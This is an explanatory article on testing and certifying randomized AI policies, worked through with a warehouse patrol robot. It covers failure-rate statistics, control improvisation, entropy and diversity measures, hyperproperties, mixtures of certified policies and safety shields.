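# Testing and certifying randomized AI policies

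## Why chance helps against opponents and complicates testing

In artificial intelligence, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it knows about its situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a randomized (or stochastic) policy gives each available action a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Designers use randomized policies mainly where someone is trying to predict the system, as in card games and security patrols. The same unpredictability makes these policies harder to test, because a system that behaves well once may act differently the next time it faces the same situation.

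A run is one complete execution of the policy in one scenario. The scenario is everything about the run that the policy does not choose, such as the layout of a building or what an opponent does. Testers of self-driving cars use these words in much the same way. *AV coverage and performance metrics* (2019), from Foretellix, a company that sells testing software for such cars, describes a run as the execution of a test with a specific random seed. Computers usually get their random draws from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The seed fixes every draw, so a tester who keeps it and recreates the scenario can replay the run.

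The support of a policy is the set of behaviors it produces with probability above zero, including those that occur only once in a million runs.

### One guard and two gates

Suppose one guard protects a site with a north gate and a south gate. Each night an intruder tries one gate, and the guard catches the intruder only by standing there. If the guard follows a fixed schedule, such as north on even dates and south on odd ones, an intruder who knows the schedule can always choose the empty gate. If the guard instead tosses a fair coin each evening to choose a gate, the intruder has a half chance of being caught at either one, and watching the guard for weeks doesn't help. This is true even if the intruder knows about the coin, as long as nobody reveals how it landed.

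The coin has to be fair because any bias leaves one gate guarded on less than half of nights. If the guard stands at the north gate on 70% of nights, the intruder's best response (the most damaging strategy against a given policy) is to try the south gate every time and meet the guard on only 30% of nights. One half is therefore the highest catch rate that the guard can guarantee. The fixed schedule also catches half the time against an intruder who picks gates at random. Randomizing helps only when the opponent can learn, as is the case for airport police who schedule patrols by chance.

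An ordinary test can rank the worse of these guards higher. If a tester repeatedly stages a break-in at the north gate, a guard who always stands there succeeds every time, while the guard who flips a coin fails about half the time. Adding a break-in at the south gate reveals the fixed guard's weakness. But the guard who flips a coin, tested once at each gate, passes both tests a quarter of the time and fails both a quarter of the time, even though flipping the coin is the best available policy.

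### The patrol robot

Suppose a security robot patrols a warehouse, drawing one route from a list each evening, while burglars record where it goes. The owner insists that the robot never enter the forklift bay. This is a hard constraint, which every possible run must meet. Because a stray pallet sometimes blocks an aisle, the robot may miss a checkpoint on at most 3% of nights, which is a soft constraint. Finally, a randomness constraint caps the probability of each route at 0.2. The list must therefore hold at least five routes, and burglars who know every route and its probability will still guess the night's patrol correctly no more than one time in five.

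Soft constraints are familiar from road testing. Foretellix's *Checking probabilistic components* (2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that strays over the line between two lanes running in the same direction. A single departure is not a bug, and one per 100 miles might be acceptable, but testers would still want to know if the rate rose tenfold on hilly ground with the sun ahead. Similarly, the robot's 3% means little unless we know which nights it averages over. A robot that misses checkpoints on 2% of nights over a year could be missing them on 20% of the nights when a late delivery fills the aisles.

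How much the owner can learn from one night's patrol depends on the requirement. If the robot enters the forklift bay, it has broken the hard constraint, but if it stays out, a route through the bay may still have a nonzero probability. A missed checkpoint could come from a robot that misses on 1% of nights or one that misses on 40%. Seeing the robot take a particular route once is very weak evidence about whether that route's probability is 0.2 or 0.9.

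### The argument that chance undermines testing

Some engineers have concluded that randomized behavior is incompatible with certification. They argue that people trust a narrow system, such as a railway signal, because its test results are repeatable. A signal that turned red in a test will turn red tomorrow under the same conditions. A randomized system may behave differently the next time, so it may have passed its tests by luck, and a certificate based on those passes may show only that it was lucky.

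The slogan for this view comes from *Safeware*, a 1995 book by the software safety expert Nancy Leveson. Menzies and Singh, in *How AI Can Help SE*, quote it as "Nondeterminism is the enemy of reliability", but the exact wording is uncertain because Menzies, Cukic and Singh (2000), in *Testing Systems That Change*, give the first word as "Indeterminacy". Nondeterminism is broader than randomization and covers any system that can behave differently in identical trials, whether through deliberate random draws or accidents of timing. Menzies and Singh reject the slogan, but they acknowledge that software engineers would find a randomized search "unpredictable, uncertifiable, and unacceptable" if it reached very different conclusions each time.

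Ordinary testing relies on repetition. In *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World*, slides from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Firesmith and Binder (2016) say many developers assume that testers can control the starting conditions and inputs, that the system responds deterministically, and that the oracle (whatever supplies the expected result) gives a single correct outcome. Under these assumptions, the same test always yields the same result. Firesmith and Binder warn that when the assumptions fail, bugs become rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce, and the oracle must accept a set of outcomes. They recommend statistical analysis wherever the desired behavior is itself random, and do not call such systems untestable.

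Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish external from internal variation. External variation comes from inputs and events, which a tester can in principle control. Internal variation comes from the timing of parallel processes or from deliberate random choices within the system, and it can make the same test case give different results on different days. Their example is NASA's Remote Agent, software that flew the Deep Space One probe without ground control. It went through a year of extensive testing, including roughly 610 documented tests before launch, but froze when it first took command because two parallel processes had run in an unlikely order that never occurred in testing. That variation was unintended, but deliberate random choices can also cause failures that hundreds of tests miss.

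A randomized system can also pass a test by luck. Safe Autonomy's *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), an excerpt from a paper by Koopman, Kane and Black, describes a test vehicle that avoids a pedestrian. The vehicle may have detected the person and steered away, its random path planner may have happened to pick a clear path, or it may have reacted to something unrelated in the surroundings. The test log records a success in every case. Koopman, Kane and Black think a credible safety argument will probably have to show that the vehicle passed each type of test by operating safely. A reader who had spent many years validating railroad signals replied more harshly, calling it "oxymoronic" to rely on such algorithms for safety.

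In the pedestrian example, the car can pass by luck in two ways. The planner may happen to choose a clear path without noticing anyone, but if it does so 60% of the time, twenty repeats will almost certainly include a collision. Or the car may steer away from a shadow beside the pedestrian, in which case it may pass all twenty, and only changing the scene will reveal the fault. This second fault doesn't depend on randomness. A deterministic car could have it and pass the same test a thousand times, so repeatable tests deserve less trust than the argument implies.

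### Replies to the argument

Tim Menzies and his co-authors spent several years answering the pessimists. In *Testing nondeterminate systems* (2000), Menzies, Cukic and colleagues accept that avoiding such systems is "a valid guideline" where reliability matters most, but add that AI software often cannot avoid nondeterminism and that many properties stay stable across all the ways a system might behave. A 2001 contribution to *Model-Based Validation of Intelligence*, a symposium held by AAAI, the main American AI society, rejected the testers' pessimism outright. It is almost certainly Menzies's work, probably the paper *Average Case Coverage for Validation of AI Systems*, because it disputes the same line from Leveson with the same reasoning.

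Menzies and Singh explain that reasoning for programs that search at random through a model containing contradictions. In their toy model, a light diet leads to health and a fatty diet leads to tranquility, and no consistent chain of reasoning can use both. The possible conclusions therefore fall into consistent groups, which they call worlds. A random search is unpredictable if it visits too few worlds to cover the range of conclusions. The number of worlds depends on a core of clashing assumptions, called the funnel. If the funnel is small, a few random tries will visit nearly all the worlds. To argue that small funnels dominate, they simulated goals that a search could reach through either a narrow funnel or a wide one. When the wide funnel was three times as large as the narrow one, the odds favored the narrow one by more than ten billion to one in 82% of the simulated cases.

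There is also experimental support. *Intelligent Testing can be Very Lazy*, by Menzies and Cukic, reports a comparison that Crawford and Baker made on six scheduling problems. A solver that guessed at random and started over after each contradiction succeeded in every trial. A systematic solver succeeded in 70% to 100% of trials, depending on the problem, and took longer on all six.

These results make it plausible that randomized search usually arrives at the same conclusions. They are much weaker as a defense of randomized behavior in a safety case, where the main concern is the unusual run. Menzies, Cukic and Singh acknowledge this in their slides, where they apply the average-case analysis only to what a test can reach and exclude the removal of faults from mission-critical systems. In the earlier paper, Menzies and colleagues also warn that a seemingly trivial change can make an easily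 tested system impossibly hard to test. For the patrol robot, convergence would be a defect, because burglars would soon learn its routes if its draws kept producing the same two.

A randomized policy may act differently on each run, but its probabilities stay the same. If the policy and the mix of scenarios don't change, the share of nights on which the robot misses a checkpoint approaches a fixed number over many nights. A tester can estimate that number and compare it with the limit. The pessimists are right that one pass is weak evidence, but a thousand runs provide much stronger evidence.

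### Failure rates and the two ways to be wrong

Testers want to know the failure rate, which is the probability that a run violates a stated requirement under a stated distribution of scenarios. They observe only the number of failures in some number of runs, which can be higher or lower than the failure rate would predict because of chance.

Suppose the owner accepts any robot that completes ten nights without missing a checkpoint. A robot that misses on 10% of nights, well over the 3% limit, will still pass about 35% of the time. Passing a policy that doesn't meet the requirement is called a false acceptance. A robot that misses on 2% of nights meets the requirement but will fail the test about 18% of the time, which is a false rejection. Requiring 100 nights without a miss nearly eliminates false acceptance of the first robot, but it raises the false rejection rate for the second to about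 87%. Because the requirement permits occasional misses, a sensible test also allows some and runs for enough nights to keep both error rates low.

The confidence level is how often a statistical procedure gives a correct statement over many repetitions. It describes the procedure, so "95% confident" does not mean that a particular robot has a 95% chance of being safe. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) uses New York's taxis as an example. In 2015 they had seven crashes involving death or serious injury, about one per 134 million miles. A self-driving fleet that covers 122.8 million miles without such a crash supports only 60% confidence that it is at least as safe, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the taxis would cover that distance without such a crash about 40% of the time.

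Rare failures take even longer to observe. By a standard calculation that Menzies and Cukic reproduce, a tester needs 4,603 runs for a 99% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. They consider such figures gross overestimates for ordinary software, because programs in use exercise only a small part of what they could do, but this objection has little force when a policy chooses at random by design. If the robot's policy gives a route through the forklift bay a probability of one in a thousand each night, an outside observer needs 4,603 nights, more than twelve years, for a 99% chance of seeing the robot take it. Someone who can read the list of routes and their probabilities may find the same fault in an afternoon.

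## Writing requirements for a distribution of behavior

A request that a robot "behave safely and unpredictably" is too vague to test. The warehouse owner's ban, 3% limit and route cap are more precise, but two careful testers could still reach opposite verdicts on the same robot if, for example, one applied the 3% limit to whole nights and the other to single checkpoints.

### Requirements on one run and on all runs

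Computer scientists call the record of a single run a trace. A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or violates on its own. The ban on the forklift bay is a trace property, because a tester can check last night's patrol against it without knowing about any other night. The 3% limit and the route cap are distribution-level specifications, which are requirements on the probabilities of behaviors, so no single trace can meet or violate them.

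A requirement on every run and a requirement on the average over runs can have similar wording. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) compare two requirements on the response time of a computer service. If the mean response time in each run must be under a second, each run passes or fails on its own. If the mean over all runs must be under a second, a very slow run is acceptable as long as such runs are rare. "Reach 97% of checkpoints every night" and "reach 97% of checkpoints over the year" differ in the same way. A robot that skips half the building once a month fails the first requirement but can still meet the second.

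The distinction also matters when somebody modifies the robot. Clarkson and Schneider point out that removing possible behaviors from a system never violates a trace property, but can violate a requirement on the system as a whole. Suppose the robot has five equally likely routes and a technician deletes a slow one. The robot still meets the hard constraint because the other four routes avoid the forklift bay, but it can no longer meet the randomness constraint, because capping each route's probability at 0.2 requires at least five routes.

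### The definition from control improvisation

The most exact way to write all three kinds of constraint together is control improvisation, a framework first developed to make computers improvise jazz. A melody generator has to follow the rules of the style, usually stay close to a reference tune, and play something different each time. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, noticed that patrol robots and software testing tools have the same kinds of requirements. Fremont and Seshia (2018), in *Reactive Control Improvisation*, extended the definition to systems that face an opponent.

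In the extended version, the policy and the opponent take turns choosing symbols from a finite list, until the sequence is n symbols long. A symbol might stand for "move one square north". The finished sequence, written π, describes one run. The set I (for "improvisations") contains every sequence of length n that satisfies the hard requirement, and the set A (for "admissible") contains the members of I that also satisfy the soft one. The policy, σ, gives a probability to each possible next symbol, given everything that has happened so far. The opponent's strategy, τ, works the same way. Together σ and τ determine the probability P of every sequence. The policy meets the specification if three conditions hold for every possible τ:

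- Hard constraint: P(I) = 1.
- Soft constraint: P(A) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the highest acceptable probability of missing the soft requirement.
- Randomness constraint: P(π) ≤ ρ for every π in I, where ρ is the highest acceptable probability of any one sequence.

For the warehouse, the set I contains the patrols that stay out of the forklift bay, and the set A contains those that also reach every checkpoint. ε is 0.03 and ρ is 0.2.

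The conditions cover every τ, including an opponent who repeats the same moves each time. Such an opponent adds no randomness, so the policy has to supply all the variety.

A generator may use the violations that a soft constraint allows to gain variety, which an owner might not expect. Fremont and colleagues illustrate this with strings of three binary digits. The hard constraint forbids two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. The soft constraint is to differ from 001 in at most one digit, which only 000, 001 and 101 do. If no string may have a probability above 1/4, three strings are too few. With ε = 1/4, a generator can add 100 and draw each of the four equally often, so it breaks the soft constraint by design a quarter of the time. Similarly, a patrol robot could skip checkpoints by design on 3% of nights to gain variety. An owner who means the 3% only as an allowance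 for stray pallets must state that in the requirement.

### A worked example with a counter

Fremont and Seshia illustrate their definition with a small game. A counter starts at zero. The policy moves first and alternates with the opponent until each has moved twice, so n = 4. Each move adds one, subtracts one or leaves the counter alone. The hard requirement is that the counter stay between −2 and 2, and the soft requirement is that it finish at zero or above. Both ε and ρ are 1/2.

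One policy that works starts by tossing a fair coin. On heads it adds one, and on its second move it brings the counter back to 1. On tails it subtracts one, and later brings the counter back to −1.

After heads the counter stands at 1, and the opponent can change it to 0, 1 or 2. The policy can return it to 1 from any of these, and the opponent's last move then leaves it at 0, 1 or 2. After tails the same steps leave it at −2, −1 or 0. The counter never leaves the permitted range, so the policy meets the hard constraint. Every run that begins with heads finishes at zero or above, whatever the opponent does, so the policy meets the soft constraint with at least the required probability of 1/2. It also meets the randomness constraint, because each sequence begins with either heads or tails and so can't have a probability above 1/2.

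These limits cannot be any tighter. If the opponent always subtracts, the only sequence that finishes at zero or above is add, subtract, add, subtract. That sequence must therefore have a probability of at least 1/2, so no policy could meet a ρ of 1/3.

Fremont and Seshia also applied the definition to a patrolling drone on a seven-by-seven grid. The drone had to visit four locations within 30 moves without hitting a second, possibly hostile drone. The second drone could not enter five squares in the middle. The soft constraint required that, with probability at least 3/4, the patrolling drone not visit any of the four locations twice. Their algorithm computed the smallest achievable ρ, 2.2 × 10⁻¹², and produced a controller that reached it. They ran the controller in simulation against one opponent that chased the drone and another that flew a fixed loop.

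A ρ that small means the drone has at least 450 billion different flights available against any opponent. But two flights count as different under the definition even if they differ by a single square, so the figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to predict when the drone will next pass a particular spot.

### A lower bound on each behavior

The 2017 definition requires the probability of every sequence in I to lie between a lower bound, λ, and the upper bound, ρ. Fremont and colleagues added λ for fuzz testing, which feeds a program many random inputs to try to trigger a bug. A tester wants every permitted input to have some chance of appearing, so λ should be above zero. For jazz, it doesn't matter if some melodies never occur, so λ can be zero while ρ limits repetition. In the binary string example, the generator that draws four strings with equal probability fails for any λ above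 zero because it never produces 010.

A patrol may need both a lower bound λ and an upper bound ρ on the probability of each route. With only the upper bound, the robot could stop using a permitted route altogether. If that route is the only one past the rear fire exit, burglars will eventually notice that the robot never checks the exit. Setting λ to 0.01 would send the robot there on at least one night in a hundred, on average. With N permitted routes, λ can't exceed 1/N and ρ can't be less than 1/N. Setting either one to exactly 1/N makes all routes equally likely. The 2018 definition for systems with opponents keeps only ρ.

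### Cap, entropy and diversity

The cap ρ limits a burglar's chance of guessing the night's route. Many researchers measure randomness by entropy instead. If route i has probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is the average surprise at learning which route the robot took. Two equally likely routes have an entropy of 1 bit, and 64 have 6 bits. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) computes policies that complete a task and whose paths have the highest possible entropy, and describes such policies as the least predictable.

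Because entropy is an average, a policy can have high entropy and still heavily favor one option. Suppose a robot takes one route on half of all nights and otherwise picks evenly among 1,024 others. Its entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely routes, but a burglar who always bets on the favorite will be right half the time instead of once in 64. Capping the probability of any one route at ρ protects better against this burglar. The cap also guarantees at least log₂(1/ρ) bits of entropy, whereas no minimum entropy guarantees a cap below one half if the list of routes can grow.

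When a system responds to its surroundings, some of the variety in its behavior comes from outside. A robot that follows a fixed rule but detours around pallets will produce a varied log, but a burglar who can see the pallets can predict every turn. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets a minimum for causal entropy, which is the sum of the entropies of the policy's actions, each calculated given the states and actions up to that moment. The fixed-rule robot has zero causal entropy. In the paper's small example, a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and then, half the time, makes another such choice, so its causal entropy is 1 + ½ = 1.5 bits.

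"Causal" means that the calculation leaves out anything that happened after each choice. If the log shows the robot in the left aisle at 1:05, its choice to turn left at 1:00 no longer looks random, but a burglar standing there at 1:00 didn't have that information.

Neither a cap nor entropy accounts for how similar two routes are. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (Gittis, Vin and Fremont, 2022) gives the example of a robot that can go through a large room by any of a million paths or a small room by any of a thousand. If all the paths are equally likely, the robot enters the large room 99.9% of the time. Someone who wants to avoid the robot cares only about which room it enters, and can predict that almost every time.

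They solve this by labeling each path, for example by the room it passes through or the charging station it uses, and setting lower and upper bounds on the probability of each label. A second pair of bounds applies to the paths within each label, so the robot can't satisfy the first pair with one fixed path per label.

For the warehouse, a useful label is the hour when the robot reaches the loading door. Suppose the owner is choosing among three requirements: no route has a probability above 0.2, the policy has at least 3 bits of entropy, or no arrival hour has a probability above 0.2. Each policy below fails at least one of them.

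| Policy | Likeliest route (at most 0.2) | Entropy (at least 3 bits) | Likeliest hour at the door (at most 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally likely routes that reach the door at different hours | 0.2, passes | 2.3 bits, fails | 0.2, passes |
| One route on half of nights, otherwise one of 1,024 others | 0.5, fails | 6 bits, passes | 0.5 or more, fails |
| 1,000 equally likely routes that all reach the door at 2 a.m. | 0.001, passes | 10 bits, passes | 1, fails |

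The set of a thousand routes looks best by the usual measures, but a burglar who knows about the 2 a.m. visit can start breaking in at the door as soon as the robot has left. The set of five routes is the safest of the three at that door, despite having the lowest entropy.

Simulations of patrols support measuring how predictable their return times (the times between visits to the same place) are, because an intruder can exploit that predictability. Duan, George and Bullo (2018), in *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance*, compared patrols that choose each next location at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. One patrol maximized the entropy of each step, and another maximized the entropy of return times. On a ring of eight locations, the first had higher entropy per step (0.99 against 0.87, using natural logarithms), while the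 second had higher return-time entropy (2.49 against 2.35).

Duan and colleagues then simulated an intruder who learns how long the robot usually stays away and attacks when the chance of capture is lowest. On a four-by-four grid, the patrol with unpredictable return times caught the intruder most often when attacks were short or of moderate length. The patrol with the most random steps caught the intruder less often, and a patrol designed for speed did so less often still. But the unpredictable patrol was slower. On a map of 12 locations in San Francisco, it took an average of about 64 minutes to reach a location, compared with about 24 for the fast patrol. Duan and colleagues regard their measure as a rule of thumb, since they didn't design the best possible defense against this intruder. An owner who can describe the intruder this precisely could set a minimum probability of capture instead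 of using entropy.

### What the threshold counts

A 3% probability of a miss can describe very different robots, depending on whether it applies to each checkpoint, each night or each year. If the robot visits 20 checkpoints a night and misses each one independently with a probability of 3%, it misses at least one on 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, of nights. If the 3% applies to whole nights, the robot misses at least one checkpoint on about 11 nights a year. If it is the probability of any miss during a whole year, the robot misses a checkpoint on only about one night in 12,000.

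If nights are independent, a failure with probability p per night has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of happening at least once in n nights. A robot that exactly meets the nightly limit has about one chance in 67,000 of going a year without a miss. A route through the forklift bay with a probability of one in a thousand per night has a 31% chance of being taken at least once in a year. If nights are not independent, for example because a stray pallet stays in the aisle for a week, misses cluster and a year without any becomes more likely. A robot at the limit has an expected 11 misses a year either way.

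In *Control Improvisation with Probabilistic Temporal Specifications*, Akkaya, Fremont and colleagues (2015) designed a system that switches a home's lights on and off to imitate absent residents. They allowed several soft constraints, each with its own ε, and used them to limit the probability of exceeding a given power consumption. They had to choose a unit of time for this limit, and they chose the hour. If a system stays within such a limit in 95% of hours, and the hours are independent, it will stay within the limit for the whole day on only 29% of days.

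The choice of unit also affects whether a randomness requirement works. Suppose the robot picks one of five routes at random on Monday and repeats it until Sunday. Each night, considered separately, meets the cap of 0.2, but burglars who watch on Monday know the route for the rest of the week. Fremont and Seshia's definition covers a run of fixed length, and they suggest that a patrol robot plan one such period at a time. So a tester who treats each night as a run must also require that no route have a probability above 0.2 given everything an observer could have seen on earlier nights.

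A pass-or-fail threshold also doesn't account for how bad a failure is. Gittis and colleagues point out that if a route's cost must be at most 5 with a probability of 0.9, a cost of 6 counts the same as a cost of 100,000, so they limit the expected cost instead. But an average can hide a rare, severe failure. A robot that takes an hour on 99 nights and gets stuck for ten hours on the hundredth averages about 65 minutes. An owner who cares about both the chance of failure and the average cost can set both limits.

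#### Average or worst scenario

Let f(s) be the failure rate in scenario s, and w(s) the share of nights on which that scenario occurs. An average requirement is Σ w(s) f(s) ≤ 0.03, while a worst-case requirement is f(s) ≤ 0.03 for every s. The robot that misses checkpoints on 20% of nights with a late delivery can meet the average requirement but will fail the worst-case one.

Control improvisation applies the worst-case standard to everything the opponent controls. If the opponent also decides where pallets go, the soft constraint must hold even if a pallet blocks an aisle every night, and a robot that needs that aisle can't meet it. An average makes more sense when pallets are left by accident, but not when burglars can place them, because the burglars will choose the scenario and the usual frequencies will no longer apply.

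#### Known or unknown opponent

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show how assumptions about the opponent affect both how varied a policy can be and how reliable its guarantees are. In their example, a regulator flies a test drone near a new delivery drone to see how the new one responds. The test drone must never collide with it, must visit four houses within ten minutes with a probability of at least 0.8, and should otherwise be as unpredictable as possible. If the regulator assumes nothing about when the new drone turns around, the test drone has to stay clear of every move the new drone could make, so its own behavior varies little and the test is poor. If data suggest that the new drone turns around at each house with a fixed probability, the test drone has more freedom, but the 0.8 guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate. A compromise is to assume that the probability of turning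 around lies within a range and require at least 0.8 for the worst value in it.

A policy that guarantees a result against every opponent may not achieve the best possible result against each one. Fremont and Seshia describe a game in which the policy first chooses between two positions. One position guarantees success against an opponent who always moves up, and the other against an opponent who always moves down, but no policy can guarantee both. A robot designed for unknown burglars may therefore do worse against a particular gang than one designed for that gang. A testable requirement must specify which opponents it covers and what they know.

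### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements concern how a system's runs, or traces, relate to one another. Clarkson and Schneider call any requirement on a system's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Formally, a trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of traces. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives an example from navigation. One run is enough to show that a robot reached its goal, but a tester has to compare that run with all the others that reach the goal to show that the robot took the shortest possible route.

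*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys languages for writing such requirements. One example requires any two code words sent over a noisy channel to differ in at least a given number of places. An owner could similarly require any two patrol routes to differ at three or more checkpoints. Another example, observational determinism, requires any two runs with the same public input to look the same to an outsider. A randomized patrol breaks this rule by design, so it needs a version that compares probabilities.

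Probabilistic noninterference requires that each of a program's public results have the same probability whatever its secret is. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives an example of a program that violates this requirement. One part of the program counts down from a secret number to zero and then sets a public result to 2, while another part sets the result to 1. The computer picks at random which part runs at each step, and the public sees whichever value was set last. If the secret is 0, the result is 1 in a quarter of runs. If the secret is 5, the countdown takes longer, and the result is 1 in only one of 4,096 runs. Both results are possible with either secret, so no single run reveals the secret for certain, but someone who can run the program repeatedly will soon work it out.

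Ordinary limits on probabilities can't express the requirement that a robot's patrols not reveal whether a vault is full. Suppose the warehouse has a vault, and the owner requires the robot to patrol past it on 10% to 20% of nights. A robot that does so on 10% of nights when the vault is empty and 20% when it is full meets the requirement, but its patrols still help burglars work out when the vault is full. The owner needs the two probabilities to be equal, and PCTL, the standard logic for probabilistic requirements, can't compare probabilities from separate runs.

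A real device may not be able to meet a requirement of exact equality. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) study a method for getting fair coin tosses from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice, use the first result if the two differ, and start again if they match. This is exactly fair if the bias never changes. Gerlach and colleagues let the probability of one side drift between 0.59 and 0.61, and used their software to show that the probabilities of the two outcomes could then differ, but never by more than 0.1. The actual worst-case gap is about 0.04. No algorithm can check every requirement that compares probabilities across runs when the system also contains free choices, but theirs checks many of the simpler ones efficiently.

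The owner could also allow a small gap for the vault. Suppose the robot passes the vault on 15% of nights when it is empty and 17% of nights when it is full. Even if the vault stayed in the same state throughout, a burglar who knows both figures would have to watch every night for almost eight years to tell whether it is full, with a 5% chance of one kind of error and a 10% chance of the other.

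## Designing the policy so that less must be tested

A robot that has stayed out of the forklift bay for 1,000 nights may still enter it later. More nights without an entry lower the estimated risk but can't rule it out, because a small enough probability of entering always fits the record. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) face the same limit in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* when they learn a model of a system from samples. A standard confidence interval can't prove that an event they have never seen is impossible, however many samples they take.

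A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for everything that can happen. If every route on the robot's list has a probability of at least 0.01, then 459 nights give a 99% chance of seeing any particular route at least once. But a designer who can guarantee that minimum must already control the list, and can check it directly for routes through the bay.

Making violations of a hard constraint impossible is better than searching for them. If every behavior in the policy's support is acceptable, the probability of a violation is zero and needs no estimate, however the policy divides its probability among those behaviors. The designer can have the policy choose at random among policies that have each passed certification, remove unsafe actions before each random choice, or have an algorithm construct the policy from its specification.

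### Drawing one certified policy per run

The simplest design keeps a short list of deterministic policies, draws one at the start of each run, and follows it to the end. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) defines this as an episodic mixture policy. For the patrol robot, each policy in the mixture is a route plus fixed rules for getting around a stray pallet. The rules matter because a detour could pass through the forklift bay even if the planned route avoids it.

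Suppose the robot draws member i with probability wᵢ. Let fᵢ(τ) be that member's failure rate when the opponent follows strategy τ, and let mᵢ be the highest value of fᵢ(τ) over all strategies. The opponent doesn't know the result of the draw, so a single τ has to serve against the whole mixture, whose failure rate is Σ wᵢ fᵢ(τ). Since no fᵢ(τ) can exceed mᵢ, every τ satisfies

Σ wᵢ fᵢ(τ) ≤ Σ wᵢ mᵢ.

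The burglar's best response is one of these strategies, so the mixture's failure rate against it is at most the weighted average of the members' worst-case failure rates. A strategy can include reactions to what the robot does during the night, so the bound also covers burglars who watch and adapt.

If no member ever enters the forklift bay, every mᵢ for that requirement is zero, and the mixture never enters it either. If every member misses a checkpoint on at most 3% of nights, the mixture does too, whatever the weights. The owner can therefore change the weights without repeating these tests.

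Testing also takes fewer runs. A deterministic member does the same thing every time in a fully specified scenario, so one simulated run per scenario is enough. With five routes and 40 pallet layouts, 200 simulated runs give the exact failure rate of every possible mixture over those layouts.

Because the bound is an average, a mixture can meet a limit that one of its members breaks. If a route that misses checkpoints on 10% of nights is used a quarter of the time, and one that misses them on 0.5% is used the rest, the overall rate stays just under 3%. Learning algorithms make use of this. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) presents one that randomizes at each episode between a policy it is still exploring and one that satisfies the constraints by a margin. An owner who wouldn't accept the 10% route on any night needs to apply the limit to each member separately.

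The bound does not account for secrecy. It equals the failure rate, Σ wᵢ mᵢ, that an opponent could cause by learning the result of each draw and using the most damaging strategy against the member drawn. In the two-gate example, a guard who always stands at the same gate has a worst-case failure rate of 100%, so the bound for the coin-tossing guard is also 100%, although the true rate is 50%. The bound is useful for the forklift bay and the checkpoints, but a tester who wants to know how well mixing protects against burglars has to work out the best response to the mixture as a whole.

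### Why the draw must last for the whole run

The derivation assumes that the robot follows one member from start to finish. If the robot draws a member again at every step, it can behave in ways that no single member would.

Suppose a pillar stands three steps ahead of the robot. Each step takes the robot one meter forward and one meter to the left or right, and it must be at least two meters off center to get past. One certified policy always goes left and another always goes right, so both clear the pillar at three meters off center. A robot that tosses a coin before every step to choose between them has eight equally likely sequences, of which only left-left-left and right-right-right are safe. The other six leave it one meter off center, so it hits the pillar 75% of the time.

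Suppose a robot can safely go left only if it keeps going left. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses a similar counterexample to argue that safety is a property of whole policies, not of individual states or actions. In the paper's example, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, but one takes it more often than the other.

If the robot draws a route only once per run, burglars who recognize the route from its first few turns know where the robot will be for the rest of the night. The designer can reduce this risk by adding points where the robot can safely draw again. For example, if every route starts and ends at the charging station, the robot can follow one route until midnight and then draw another. Five routes for each half of the night give 25 possible patrols, each with a probability of 0.04 if the draws are uniform and independent.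 The failure rate for the night is at most the sum of the failure-rate bounds for the two halves.

### Removing unsafe actions with a shield

A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions without changing the rest of the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, introduced the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error and would otherwise try dangerous actions while learning. The shield can stay in place after training, so a tester can rely on it without understanding the policy.

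*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes how to compute a shield with the software it presents. The designer first supplies a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after each action. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For the forklift bay, it must include the robot's position and the pallets but not the contents of the shelves. If an opponent may interfere, or the designer wants a worst-case guarantee, the model can replace the probabilities with an adversary's choices.

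The software then calculates the risk of each action a in each state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and v(s′) is the lowest probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from s′, if the robot acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold δ. It can remove the other actions before the policy draws, or replace an unsafe action after the draw. If no action meets the threshold, it allows only those with the lowest risk.

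A shield with δ = 0 corrects the robot that tosses a coin at every step. Both directions are safe at first. Once the robot has gone left, a step to the right would make a collision unavoidable, so the shield removes that option. It does the same before the last step. The robot then always clears the pillar, but only its first choice is still random.

#### How shielding makes a policy predictable

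When a shield removes actions, the remaining ones become more likely. If a policy chooses among five aisles with a probability of 0.2 each and the shield removes three, the other two rise to 0.5 each. A policy that met the cap on route probabilities before shielding may therefore exceed it afterwards, so any test of unpredictability has to include the shield.

A zero threshold can be especially restrictive, because when a completely safe alternative exists, it removes every action with any chance of leading to an unsafe state. If the robot in the model could skid into the forklift bay from any of the three aisles beside it, the shield closes all three and may leave the robot with a single route.

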